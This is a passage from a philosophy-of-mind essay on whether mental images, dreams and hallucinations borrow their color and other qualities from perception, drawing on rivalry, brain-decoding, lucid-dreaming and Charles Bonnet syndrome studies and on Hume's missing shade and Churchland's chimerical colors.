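He also doubts that a merely "functional" space explains anything. Two cells in a computer's table of numbers count as neighbors only because a programmer treats them that way, and a program could read the cells in any order. An imagined color space would explain just as little if its distances only summarized Ana's answers. The perceived space avoids this objection because Ana cannot choose which real samples she can tell apart. The imagined space needs a similar constraint that she does not choose.

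Pylyshyn calls his proposal a null hypothesis and admits that he doesn't really believe imagery is just like other reasoning. He complains that nobody has properly specified the difference. The best reply in defense of the view that imagery borrows from perception would be an effect of imagery that people neither control nor expect.

### How an image affects what people see next

In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and a person usually sees one while the other is suppressed. Pearson, Clifford and Tong (2008), in *The Functional Impact of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception*, briefly presented a green vertical grating (a pattern of stripes) to the left eye and a red horizontal one to the right every 10.75 seconds. After each presentation, observers reported which grating they saw.

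When the seven observers did nothing between presentations, they saw the same grating as the previous time on about 80 percent of presentations. This percentage fell sharply when they imagined the other grating between presentations, so imagining a grating made them more likely to see it next. Imagining the grating they had just seen raised the percentage slightly, but not reliably.

Pearson and colleagues included mock displays without real rivalry to check whether observers were reporting what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Imagery did not affect reports of those displays. The effect of imagery grew with the time spent imagining, up to 15 seconds, whereas attending to one of two overlaid gratings had its full effect after one second. A background as bright as the gratings eliminated the effect of imagery but not that of attention.

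Imagining a grating affected later rivalry much as seeing a faint one did. A real grating at about 40 percent of normal brightness also made the same pattern more likely to be seen during later rivalry, and this effect also grew with time and survived five seconds of a demanding letter task. A strong stimulus tends to have the opposite effect. According to *Between-Subject Variability in the Influence of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception*, clearly perceiving one of the pictures before rivalry makes a person less likely to see it afterward, because the visual system adapts to it.

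In the most useful experiment for our question, five observers imagined one of the gratings for four seconds and then saw a rivalry display rotated by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees. With no rotation, the bias toward the imagined grating was 74 percent, where chance is 50. The bias weakened as the angle grew, in a pattern statistically indistinguishable from the one that followed a real grating. Tacit knowledge is a poor explanation of this result, because the observers were never asked how similar two orientations were and probably had no beliefs about how a tilt of 22.5 degrees affects rivalry. The orientation that benefits most also indicates where the image lies among seen orientations.

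But this is an anchor for orientation. The experimenters rotated the gratings without changing their colors, so the fall in the bias does not show where an imagined hue falls among perceived hues. To test that, they could ask people to imagine red and then vary the rival colors in small steps toward orange. The evidence also fits Rosenthal's view better than Clark's, since Clark denies that there are mental qualities of shape or location and would presumably say the same about orientation.

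These experiments had only four to seven observers per group, but the method has held up fairly well. *Why Indecisive Trials Matter* cites later studies in which the size of the bias correlates with people's reports of their own imagery and distinguishes people who report having no imagery from others. Some versions have observers detect a probe, so they don't depend on reports of which picture was dominant. Unconscious imagery also seems to affect the score. If so, an image could have an orientation that the person is not aware of, as Rosenthal would expect, and a high score would not prove that the person experienced an image.

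### Shared codes and their limits

Researchers can look for an anchor more directly in brain recordings, through cross-decoding. Stokes and colleagues trained a classifier on activity recorded in a visual area while people looked at the letters X and O, and it could then identify which letter they were imagining, as *Multivariate Cross-Classification* describes. *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* lists several similar successes, some in early visual cortex and others in higher areas. The areas may differ because early ones take part only when a task calls for fine detail.

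Telling X from O is a coarse test. A classifier with two options succeeds if the imagined letter falls on the right side of a boundary, so its success doesn't show whether images keep the distances between percepts. The code it picks up may also be too abstract to show this. In a follow-up, imagined letters matched seen letters at several positions in the visual field, so the shared pattern reflected shape but not location.

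Recordings from single cells illustrate the worry about abstraction. In *Spiking the Mind*, Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026) review a study of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Of these neurons, 88 percent responded selectively to the same thing, such as a certain person's face, whether the patient saw it or imagined it. A later study found that some such neurons also respond to the written name. Neurons that respond to a name are more likely to encode a concept than a mental quality such as red*.

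A better test compares whole sets of distances. *Shared Neural Representation between Motor Execution and Kinesthetic Imagery* tabulates the differences in brain activity among four finger taps that people made and four that they imagined. Comparing the imagined taps with one another tests whether they keep the order of the real taps, and comparing them with the real taps tests whether they have the same place as the real ones. A classifier trained on one kind of tap worked on the other only in the hand area of the left motor cortex.

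Studies of this kind of structure in vision have found considerable differences between perception and imagery. *Semantic and Emotional Content of Imagined Representations in Human Occipitotemporal Cortex* used 200 objects and found that the same visual region was active in both but represented different features of the objects. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* compared brain activity with the distances between pictures in an artificial neural network that models human vision. It found that these distances matched activity in the brain's visual network when people saw the pictures, but detected no match when people imagined them.

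The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because imagery produced much less activity in visual cortex than perception did, and noise could hide a match in a weak signal. Still, the two findings count against the idea that a mental image is a complete replay of a percept.

Other experiments suggest that the replay is blurred. Jesse Breedlove and colleagues reported in 2020 that each small patch of tissue in early visual areas responds to a larger region of space, and to coarser detail, when people imagine something than when they see it. Serra Favila and colleagues found in 2022 that spatial precision falls about threefold from early to later visual areas when people see something, but not when they recall it. Both findings fit the suggestion that an image occupies a region of the quality space. However, they concern position and detail, and an image blurred in space could still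 have a specific hue.

Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose a more basic difference. In perception, signals from the eye make neurons in early visual areas fire. In imagery, signals travel back from higher areas, and such feedback mostly adjusts existing activity, often by reducing it. They suggest that imagining red would mainly quiet other neurons rather than make "red" neurons fire more. Here is an invented example, in spikes per second.

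| | Neurons that prefer red | Neurons that prefer orange | Neurons that prefer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Seeing red | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Imagining red | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Whether Ana's image has N-red, the neural property that goes with seeing tomato red, depends on how we define N-red. The firing rates when she imagines red are nothing like those when she sees it, but the profiles are closely related, because the gaps between neighboring groups are equal within each row, though five times smaller in imagery. Firing rates would be too strict a definition even for perception if they also change with how brightly the tomato is lit. A profile looks more promising, and under that definition the order of colors could stay the same despite a large change in activity.

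The hypothesis is far from established, since nobody has recorded spikes from early visual areas while a person imagines something. *Different Mechanisms for Supporting Mental Imagery and Perceptual Representations* (2023) provides some support, because imagining a pattern reversed the effects of adaptation, apparently by suppressing competing patterns. But imagining motion can bias later judgments of real motion in the opposite direction, much as watching real motion does, which suggests that imagery makes neurons fire in the area that detects motion. Koenig-Robert and colleagues accept this and confine their proposal to early visual areas.

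### What vividness is

Even if Ana's mental image has exactly the hue of the tomato she saw, it will probably be fainter than her perception was. David Hume said that perceptions and ideas differ in "force and vivacity". In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he claimed that the idea of red we form in the dark and the impression of red we get in sunshine differ only in degree.

The vividness of an image differs from its brightness, because people can picture a black cat vividly and a snowfield faintly. Vividness would also fit badly as a separate dimension of the quality space, next to hue, saturation and brightness, because Rosenthal's method finds dimensions by varying stimuli. An experimenter can make a tomato paler or dimmer, but that changes which color Ana sees. No change to the tomato would make her see the same color with the force of an image.

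Another possibility is that faint images are imprecise. In *Visual imagery vividness appears to be independent of perceptual and memory precision*, Thorudottir, Asgeirsson and Sigurdardottir (2025) expected people with weak or no imagery to be worse at retrieving details such as an object's color, but did not find this. The result is evidence against equating vividness with precision, but it is not decisive, because a person may remember a color accurately without using an image, and two people who call their images vivid may not mean the same thing.

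Vividness may also combine several features. In the pilot study for *A Novel Approach to Characterizing the Visual Dimensions of Mental Imagery Vividness*, 88 people rated the vividness of their images, then adjusted the sharpness, opacity and color saturation of an abstract picture to match their imagery. Saturation belongs to the color space and sharpness is close to precision, but opacity seems to fit neither. The philosopher Peter Fazekas also divides vividness into how intense an experience seems and how specific its content is. If vividness has several parts, Ana's image could be vivid in one way and faint in another.

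Intensity is the aspect of imagery that most plausibly lies outside the quality space. A 2015 review by Joel Pearson and others, also called *Mental Imagery*, concludes that imagery works like a weak form of perception, as the rivalry experiments suggest. *Vivid Imagery Is Reported Faster than Weak Imagery* compares its finding to detection, where people are quicker to report a stimulus's presence than its absence. People may therefore judge vividness partly by how strong a signal is, whatever it represents.

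In the table of firing rates, the profile could determine the color and the size of the gaps could determine the intensity. Ana's image would then have the same hue as her percept at a fifth of the intensity. But if the noise stayed the same, smaller gaps would also make neighboring shades harder to distinguish, so less intense images should be less precise. The finding by Thorudottir and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account unless the noise shrinks too or people use something other than their images to remember colors.

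### Whether imagery is a kind of perception

Some philosophers would say that the borrowing is easy to explain because imagery is itself perceptual. Bence Nanay defines mental imagery as perceptual processing that is not triggered by corresponding stimulation of the relevant sense. This definition covers much more than deliberate picturing, and the processing need not be conscious. In *Unconscious Mental Imagery*, he adapts an argument about perception. If people are unaware of an image, but it primes them as a conscious image would, they have an unconscious image. He acknowledges that suitable behavior is harder to find for imagery than for perception. The bias in rivalry may be an example of such behavior.

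Dan Cavedon-Taylor objects that this view misclassifies the inability to form images. If imagery is a perceptual state, a person who can't form images has a perceptual disorder, yet that person may see perfectly well. Pylyshyn similarly points to many reports of people with impaired vision but normal imagery, and of people with normal vision but little or no imagery.

A defender of Nanay can reply that one part of a system may fail while the rest works, and that the failed part still belongs to the system. Someone could lose the feedback that produces images and keep the pathway from the eyes, or the other way around. This seems a fair answer to the cases of damage, but it makes "perceptual" a rather undemanding label. Imagery would count as perceptual because it uses some of the machinery of vision, and we would still have to find out whether that machinery produces the same qualities in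 imagery as in vision.

Cavedon-Taylor also rejects the weaker view that an image represents a perceptual experience, so that to picture a tomato is to represent *seeing* a tomato. He replies that some images are about the surroundings. When Ana pictures a new sofa against her living-room wall, she wants to know how the sofa would fit there, and her image is accurate or inaccurate about the room.

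The weaker view would threaten borrowing more than his own does. If Ana's image only represented an experience of red, it could represent red* without having it, just as a sentence about a loud noise can be silent. Denying that imagery is perception has no similar consequence, since an imagined grating could still have an orientation that biases rivalry much as a faintly seen one does.

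## Qualities in dreams and hallucinations

An experimenter can ask Ana to picture a grating and then test how this affects what she sees. But she usually can't take part in a test while she is dreaming, so most of what anyone knows about her dreams comes from what she says after waking. Someone could therefore doubt that she experiences anything while asleep, a doubt that hardly arises about mental images. If she experiences nothing, her dream has no conscious redness for a theory of mental qualities to explain.

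### Whether sleepers have experiences

Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that anyone who is in a state of consciousness is not sound asleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), he thought that dream reports only superficially resemble reports of experiences. On this view, a dream in which Ana is afraid gives us no more reason to say that she felt fear in her sleep than a dream in which she climbs a mountain gives us to say that she climbed one. Thomas Nagel replied that Malcolm had only made a point about how we use the word "experience", which leaves open what happens in a dreamer's mind. The comparison with climbing is also weaker for mental qualities, because Ana cannot climb without something to climb, but her dream could have red* with nothing red in the room.

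Daniel Dennett's doubt is harder to dismiss. On his "cassette theory", a dream is a ready-made memory that the brain inserts at the moment of waking. Ana would remember a red tomato without having experienced one during the night, and any redness would belong to her remembering it. Alfred Maury had suggested something similar in the nineteenth century, after a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution by guillotine. He woke to find the headboard had fallen on his neck. The plot had seemed to lead up to an accident he couldn't have foreseen, so he supposed the whole dream had arisen as he woke.

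A report after waking can't settle this, because Ana would say the same thing either way. But lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can signal during a dream by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed on with an experimenter. They do this in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage after which people most often report dreams. They can also mark the start and end of a task, and some dreamed actions take slightly longer than the same actions in waking life. A memory that arrives all at once would not produce signals spread out over time.

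In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues (2026) gave lucid dreamers a small set of signals, mostly sniffs, for reporting whether their eyes were open or closed in the dream and whether there was anything to see. Eleven people produced 150 signals in REM sleep. In the examples the paper describes, what the dreamers said after waking fits their signals, which is some evidence that they weren't sniffing without experiencing anything, as a sleepwalker might open a door.

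When lucid dreamers closed their dreamed eyes, the scene faded only about half the time. One participant kept seeing the same view with eyes open and shut. This counts a little against the idea that dreamers simply act out their beliefs about seeing, as Pylyshyn thought people do in deliberate imagery. Everyone knows that shutting your eyes blocks your view, so if that belief controlled the dream, the scene should have vanished nearly every time. But lucid dreamers may also believe that the usual rules don't apply in dreams.

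One could still defend the cassette theory for non-lucid dreams, which are the majority. The best evidence against that defense comes from people with REM sleep behavior disorder, who lack the paralysis that normally accompanies REM sleep. They run or fight in bed, and their movements often match the dreams they later report.

Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, examines several kinds of skepticism about dreams and defends a moderate position. She argues that we can trust dream reports as evidence of experience if researchers collect them under good conditions, for example by waking people at chosen moments while recording their brain activity. Melanie Rosen is more doubtful, because people forget dreams quickly. Both accept that sleepers have experiences, but it remains uncertain how much detail they still remember in the morning. People seem to be especially bad at reporting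 color.

### The color of remembered dreams

In 1942, 70.7 percent of the college sophomores who answered a questionnaire said they rarely or never saw colors in their dreams. Similarly, the dream researcher Calvin Hall wrote in 1951 that only 29 percent of dreams had any color, and he called these dreams "technicolored" (Mind Hacks, *the amazing technicolour dream hoax*, 2008). When Schwitzgebel repeated the 1942 questionnaire with his own students, significantly more of them reported color (*Do People Still Report Dreaming in Black and White?*, 2001).

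Writers from Aristotle to Descartes generally assumed that dreams have color. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *Why Did We Think We Dreamed in Black and White?*, connects the later view that dreams are black and white with the rise of black-and-white film. He thinks it unlikely that dreams changed so much. If our opinions about such a basic feature of dreams can shift with technology, we know less about our dreams than we suppose.

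The explanation from film and television does not fit the timing perfectly. Cognition and Culture's *The color of dreams* points out that by the early 1960s the vast majority of people waking from REM sleep reported colored dreams, although they went on watching black-and-white television for the rest of the decade. This also makes the old questionnaires look even less reliable, since people who were thinking back over their dreams in general had denied dreaming in color. That difference is roughly what we should expect if Windt is right about reporting conditions.

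Dreams may also be neither colored nor black and white. Schwitzgebel (2002) describes "a certain indeterminacy of color", in which a thing in a dream might be no particular shade and not gray either. Quality-space theory can make sense of this. Gray is the part of the color space where saturation is zero, so a tomato in a black-and-white dream would have a color quality just as a red one would. A tomato of indeterminate color would occupy either an enormous region of the space or no place in it. A dreamer who has to choose between "colored" and "black and white" on a questionnaire may well choose whichever matches the films she watches, even if her dream was indeterminate.

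So when Ana says in the morning that the tomato in her dream was red, she may be remembering red* or filling in the color from what she knows about tomatoes. A dream of a blue tomato would be better evidence, because she would not fill in blue from that knowledge.

### Whether dreaming is a kind of imagining

Indeterminate color in dreams would be unsurprising if dreaming were a kind of imagining. *Dreaming in color* (2007), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, sets out the view that dreamers have imagery, much as people do when they follow a story or daydream, rather than the kind of sensory experience that perceivers have. Colin McGinn holds this view about what dreamers seem to see, Ernest Sosa holds a similar view about what they seem to believe, and Jonathan Ichikawa holds both. Many other philosophers think that dreams are hallucinations that feel like perception.

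If dreams borrow their qualities from perception, the dispute over whether they are imaginings or hallucinations is about how much they borrow. If they are imaginings, the evidence about imagery applies to them, including the evidence that images are faint and blurred. If they are hallucinations, their qualities may be as specific as those of seeing. Windt expects some aspects of dreams to be more like perception and others more like imagination. In *Relocating dreams on the conceptual map* (2017), an interview with Bucci and Millière, she argues that dreaming challenges our usual ways of classifying mental states.

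Ichikawa supports the view that dreams are imaginings by citing lucid dreams in which people control what happens, since control is characteristic of imagining. But people with aphantasia, who cannot form images at will, often still have visual dreams. Cecily Whiteley concludes that if dreams are imaginings, they are not the kind we actively produce. Accounts of lucid dreaming partly support her. According to The Transmitter's *Watching the mind build a world*, lucid dreamers often can't make something appear by wishing for it, and have to expect it to be there, perhaps behind a door.

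*The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* (2025) found that people rated their dreams as visually more vivid than their voluntary images, but less vivid in sound, smell, taste and touch. These ratings rely on memory, however, and the history of black-and-white dreams is a reason to treat them with caution.

Eye movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on such ratings. People can follow a slowly moving object smoothly, but when they only imagine the object, their eyes usually advance in small jumps. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) asked lucid dreamers to hold out a thumb in a dream, move it slowly in a circle or along a line, and follow it with their eyes. The dreamers marked the beginning and end of the task by looking left and right twice. While awake, they also did the task with their eyes open and,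 with their eyes closed, imagined doing it.

Six of the seven participants succeeded in at least one lucid dream, completing 27 trials in all. Compared with imagination, smooth eye movement took up about 25 percentage points more of the circle-tracking time in perception and about 22 points more in dreaming. A statistical model based on smoothness and the number of jumps distinguished dreaming from imagining with about 99 percent accuracy. One man also dreamed of practicing the task in the laboratory without realizing that he was asleep. His eyes moved smoothly for more than 90 percent of the time and made no jumps, so the effect may not require lucidity.

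LaBerge and colleagues found no significant difference between dreaming and perception, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest one. For the circles, they estimated about half a jump per second more in dreams. The dreamers were also following their own thumbs, so the commands that moved the dreamed arm might have helped guide their eyes, whatever the thumb looked like. Following a dreamed object that moves by itself, such as a passing car, would be a cleaner test if lucid dreamers could arrange one.

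During a lucid dream, one participant imagined the moving target instead of looking at one, and her eyes jumped as they do in waking imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Gregory that nobody can have two separate visual images at once, although we can easily picture one scene while seeing another. If Gregory is right, and if she could still see the dream around her while she imagined the target, then her dream wasn't imagery. But she may have lost sight of the dream for those few seconds, and this evidence comes from only one person.

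The results support borrowing for motion and position more than for color. When a dreamer's eyes smoothly trace a circle, the recording shows the path of the dreamed thumb, which loosely ties that path to the paths that people see. Ordinary eye movements in sleep would not be enough evidence because, as *Phasic REM* (2025) notes, they also occur in blind people who report no visual dreams. Smooth tracking would presumably look the same whether the dreamed thumb was pink, gray or of no definite color.

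### What decoders find in a dream

Color should be easier to study through brain recordings. Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) used cross-decoding in *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*. Three people slept in an MRI scanner, and the researchers woke them shortly after they fell asleep to ask what they had been seeing. They repeated this until each person had given at least 200 visual reports. They used the nouns in these reports to define about 20 categories per person, such as male, car and street. They recorded each person's brain activity while he looked at pictures of those things, trained decoders on these recordings, and applied the decoders to the activity recorded in the seconds just before each awakening.

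In Horikawa and Kamitani's Japanese summary of the study, *睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, decoders that chose between two categories did significantly better than chance for 137 of 405 pairs, and decoders that looked for a single category did so for 18 of 60. If the researchers used the common 5 percent threshold, luck alone would produce about 20 pairs and 3 categories, so the effect is real but patchy. Science News' *Dream contents deciphered by computer* reports an average accuracy of 70 percent for choosing between two objects, where guessing would give 50 percent. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Figure Out What You See While You’re Dreaming* reports 60 percent, perhaps because the figures cover different sets of pairs.

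The researchers trained the decoders only on waking perception, so the decoders' success means that seeing a car and dreaming of one share some pattern of brain activity. The pattern was clearest in higher visual areas. Activity in an area that responds to faces helped detect people in dreams, and activity in an area that responds to places helped detect streets and buildings. Decoding scores were highest in roughly the last 15 seconds before waking, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dreams arise only as the sleeper wakes.

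This decoding didn't require the dreams to have color. One of the men described a hall with a mother, a boy and a girl, and added that he didn't think there was any color. A decoder could still find the people in that dream. Horikawa and Kamitani say that nobody yet knew whether the method could recover the colors or shapes in a dream.

Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, came closer to sensory features in a later analysis of the sleep recordings of two of the men. They used an artificial neural network that recognizes objects in pictures, with early layers that respond to simple features and later layers that respond to complex ones. They trained decoders to predict, from brain activity during seeing, how strongly units in each layer would respond to the picture. When applied to the sleep recordings, the decoders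 produced values that correlated with those typical of the dreamed objects, mainly in the middle and later layers. These values also identified the right category more often than chance when it was paired with a wrong one drawn from more than 15,000.

Middle layers are closer than a label such as "car" to how things look, so this is better evidence that dreams reuse codes for visual features. But the analysis could hardly have detected a dreamed color. Suppose Ana dreams of a red car. Horikawa and Kamitani would compare the decoded features with an average over many pictures of cars, some red and some white or black. In their main analysis, they would also average her brain activity over all her dreams of cars. Both steps remove most of what is specific to red. They acknowledge that their method was insensitive to low-level features and leave color and contrast to future work. They also found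 that the brain areas that carried the most information about dreamed objects were more like those for imagined objects than those for seen ones, whereas the eye movements suggest that dreaming is more like seeing. But the two studies concern different stages of sleep, and a dream in REM sleep may be closer to perception than one at sleep onset.

To test borrowing, researchers would need many dreams of the same object in different colors, such as red and green tomatoes, and a decoder that had learned red and green from quite different things. They could then test whether dreamed orange falls between dreamed red and dreamed yellow in the code for seen colors. Larger collections of recordings exist, such as *A dream EEG and mentation database* (2025), which covers 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, but scalp recordings are poorly suited to detecting small differences in hue.

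Dreams might also help separate how a thing looks from what the dreamer takes it to be. The Transmitter mentions the familiar experience of dreaming about your dog when the animal in the dream is a penguin. A decoder trained on pictures would be tracking how the animal looked if it returned "penguin", and the dreamer's sense of what was there if it returned "dog". That sense need not involve any visual quality.

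### Hallucinating after losing sight

People who hallucinate while awake can describe what they see as they see it, so they don't have to remember it after waking, as dreamers usually do. Reports from people with Charles Bonnet syndrome are particularly useful. These people have lost some or all of their sight, have no psychiatric disorder or cognitive decline that would explain the hallucinations, and usually know that what they see isn't real. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2026) estimates that about 20 percent of people with moderate to severe visual impairment will experience the syndrome. Their hallucinations range from flashes and colored patterns to faces, animals and moving scenes.

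In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of such patients, and others have since scanned people with induced hallucinations. *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia* summarizes the findings. When people hallucinate blobs of color, activity increases in the part of the cortex that specializes in color. Hallucinating faces is associated with activity in a region that specializes in faces, and hallucinating patterns with activity in one that specializes in geometrical forms.

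This provides the link with color that the dream studies lack, but the link is coarse. Increased activity in a color area suggests that a hallucination has some color quality, but it doesn't show whether that quality is red* or green*, because seeing either color would activate the area. To distinguish them, researchers would need to train a decoder on seen colors, and many of these patients can no longer see colors well enough to provide the training data.

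The most common explanation of the syndrome is that visual areas become overactive when they lose their normal input. If so, the hallucinations come from the same machinery that used to serve sight, as borrowing requires. Firbank, daSilva Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of structural brain changes in Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, found brain changes in people with eye disease, but no difference in the cortex or white matter between those who had hallucinations and those who did not. Hallucinations can also follow a temporary loss of input. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 people with normal sight wore blindfolds for five days. Ten of them hallucinated, most beginning within the first day.

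One case raises the question of whether mental qualities depend only on what a person can currently discriminate. *Functional MRI study in a case of Charles Bonnet syndrome* describes a man of 62 who had always had one weak eye and then lost most of the sight in the other to a disease of the optic nerve. A month later he was seeing "moving red and blue miniature cartoons". He failed all twelve plates on a standard test of color vision, but he could do no better than count fingers with his better eye, so he may have failed because he couldn't make out the plates. Suppose, though, that he could no longer tell red things from blue ones. If his mental qualities depended only on what he could discriminate at the time, his hallucinations could not have had the quality red*. It seems better to say that his earlier perception fixed his quality space, and that states which once let him tell red from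 blue can still occur with their old qualities.

### Matching a hallucination to a real stimulus

A hallucination could be placed more firmly in the quality space if the person could compare it with something real while it lasted. Pearson, Chiou and colleagues (2016), in *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population*, found a way to do this. They flickered a plain white ring on a black background, and people with normal sight saw light gray blobs moving around it, first in one direction and then in the other. Flicker that fills the whole visual field produces a changing mixture of colors, shapes and movements that is very hard to measure, but the ring reduces the hallucination to one simple pattern.

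To measure the hallucination's strength, the researchers placed a second ring, with real gray blobs on it, inside the first. Participants said whether the real blobs had higher or lower contrast than the hallucinated ones. Here are invented results for Ana.

| Contrast of the real blobs | Trials on which Ana says their contrast is higher |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% |
| 6% | 65% |
| 8% | 90% |

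She would be equally likely to give either answer at a contrast of about 5 percent, halfway between the two middle rows, so that is where the real blobs match her hallucination. In two experiments with 28 and 24 people, the matching contrast varied with the speed of the flicker and was highest at about 11 flashes per second. *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena* (2023) similarly found that, with a different kind of flicker, people saw grids, cobwebs, spirals and tunnels most intensely at 10 flashes per second.

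The match is an anchor, and because Ana sees the real and the hallucinated blobs at once, she doesn't need to remember either. It still relies on her judgment, which could be consistently too high or too low. Other results by Pearson and colleagues are harder to attribute to a habit of judgment. In a task with right and wrong answers, people had to say whether a faint moving pattern was on the left or right of the ring, and they did better when it moved in the same direction as the hallucinated blobs. This suggests that hallucinated and real motion share some processing. People whose blobs often changed direction also tended to see frequent reversals in an ambiguous rotating sphere, which suggests the same thing, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

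The hallucination also seems to arise in the brain, not just in the eye. The researchers showed each eye its own ring, flickering 2.5 times per second. When the rings alternated, cells that receive signals from both eyes should have received about five flashes per second, which is closer to the best rate of 11. People then saw stronger blobs than when the rings flashed together, although the flicker reaching each eye was the same. When the rings flickered 21 times per second, alternating them moved the combined rate further from 11 and made the blobs weaker.

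The blobs count as internally generated because nothing blob-shaped or moving causes them, but they still depend on a stimulus, a real flickering ring that the person is looking at. Fiona Macpherson has argued for a category of this kind, in which someone perceives a real object and hallucinates some of its properties. The blobs are therefore more like the yellow that people see in a gray banana than the red of a dreamed tomato. They are good evidence that a state can have a quality that its stimulus lacks, but weaker evidence about states with no relevant stimulus.

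The results may not extend to other hallucinations either. In *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld*, Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024) compared flicker with a uniform, featureless field of view and found that the resulting hallucinations differed in frequency, complexity and content. In *Flickering Stimuli Do Not Reliably Induce Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson’s Disease*, none of seven patients who regularly hallucinated saw their usual hallucinations when they looked at flickering light. The ring also anchors only contrast and motion. When Pearson and colleagues made the ring alternate between red and green of equal brightness, people saw no pattern more than 60 percent of the time. To anchor a hallucinated hue, experimenters would have to return to flicker that produces colors and find a way to keep those colors steady long enough to match them.

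Colors are harder to match in a dream, because Ana can't hold a paint sample next to the dreamed tomato. She could memorize a few samples before going to sleep and, in a lucid dream, sniff once if the tomato looked like the first and twice if it looked like the second. She wouldn't have to wait until morning to report the match, but she would be comparing the tomato with a remembered color, and her memory of it might change along with everything else in the dream. Lucid dreamers report that text, clocks and even their own hands look different when they look again, so the tomato might not keep its color long enough for a second comparison. An experimenter could instead shine a colored light through her eyelids. But if the light colored the dream, Ana would to some extent be seeing the light, so she would no longer be matching a color experienced without a stimulus.

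## Experienced qualities that no ordinary stimulus produces

Ana has seen plenty of red things, so a dreamed tomato with red* would have a quality that perception had already given her. A harder case for borrowing would be an experience of a quality that nothing the person has perceived could have supplied. The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti denies that this ever happens. Macpherson's *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications* quotes him as saying that people dream, imagine and hallucinate only combinations of what they have met in the world.

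A counterexample could be mild or drastic. Ana might imagine a shade she has never seen but could have. She might experience a color more extreme than any surface or lamp can show her. Or she might have sensations belonging to a sense or body part she has never had.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out all the others in order, the man will notice a gap where two neighboring shades differ more than the others do. Hume thought the man could form an idea of the missing shade, although this contradicts Hume's own principle that simple ideas copy earlier impressions. He considered the exception too unusual to worry about.

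Quality-space theory doesn't have to make an exception for Hume's missing shade of blue. A man who has seen every shade of blue but one could tell the missing shade from its neighbors if someone showed it to him, so his quality space already has a place for it, even though none of his mental states has occupied that place. If the shades on either side are at 4 and 6 on a row of blues, measured in just-noticeable differences, the missing one is at (4 + 6) / 2 = 5. He could average hue, saturation and brightness in the same way.

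He does need to judge how different the two neighbors look, because matching alone would not reveal the width of the gap. If we remove patch 3 from the earlier row of five, in which only immediate neighbors match, all the remaining neighbors still match except 2 and 4. That mismatch reveals a gap, but the patches on either side would also fail to match if two patches were missing.

Most of the rules for borrowing can place an image of the missing shade. The man could judge that the imagined shade lies between its neighbors, and a decoder that had learned how brain activity changes along the row could find a value halfway between the neighbors' values. Only the same-type rule needs loosening, to include the type of state that the shade would cause in him if he saw it.

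None of this establishes that he could form the image. Macpherson says most people report being unable to visualize colors they have never seen, though she thinks Hume's shade is probably an exception because it is hardly novel. Interpolation also becomes less reliable as the gap between the known shades widens. Someone who had never seen any blue would have only violet and green to interpolate from.

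### Colors more extreme than any surface

In Rosenthal's construction, the space ends where a further change makes the stimulus imperceptible. This describes the end of the spectrum well, where red light gives way to infrared, but not the limit of saturation. If an experimenter shows Ana more and more saturated reds, the series ends when no ordinary light would look more saturated to her, though she still sees the last one perfectly well. This leaves open whether she could have a more saturated quality.

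Johnston (2004), in *The Obscure Object of Hallucination*, thinks people can experience qualities that no ordinary stimulus produces. Macpherson describes a procedure in which someone looks at a bright green light in a dark room for about twenty minutes, then projects the red afterimage onto a red surface. The result is supposed to be a "supersaturated" red. According to the course notes *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, Johnston uses this example to argue that hallucinations let people pick out new properties, as well as repeating ones they already know.

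Churchland (2007), in *Chimerical Colors*, a chapter of *Neurophilosophy at Work*, derives a family of such colors from a standard model of color vision. The eye has three types of cone, which respond most to long (L), medium (M) or short (S) wavelengths. Cells further along compare the cones' signals, and each has a resting level of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

- Green–red: 50 + (L − M)/2
- Blue–yellow: 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
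- Black–white: 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

Here B is the brightness of the surroundings, and high values mean red, yellow and white respectively. The darkest possible black has a third value of 0, which requires L = M = S = 0 and B = 100. The first two values must then both be 50, which means no hue. So, if the cells are in their normal state, ordinary light cannot produce a color that is as dark as black and also green.

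Tired cells can break this rule. In Churchland's example, staring at a red circle raises the activity of the green–red cells to 95, but it gradually falls to about 55. The cells then respond 40 points too low to whatever the person looks at next. If we apply that shift to three backgrounds and keep the blue–yellow value at 50, the model predicts the following.

| Ana looks next at | Green–red | Black–white | What she should see |
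|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 10 | 50 | An ordinary green afterimage |
| Black | 10 | 0 | A green as dark as black |
| White | 10 | 100 | A green as bright as white, which seems to glow |

Churchland calls the impossibly dark colors "stygian". He also describes a "hyperbolic" orange, which people should see if they stare at a pale blue-green and then look at the most saturated orange available.

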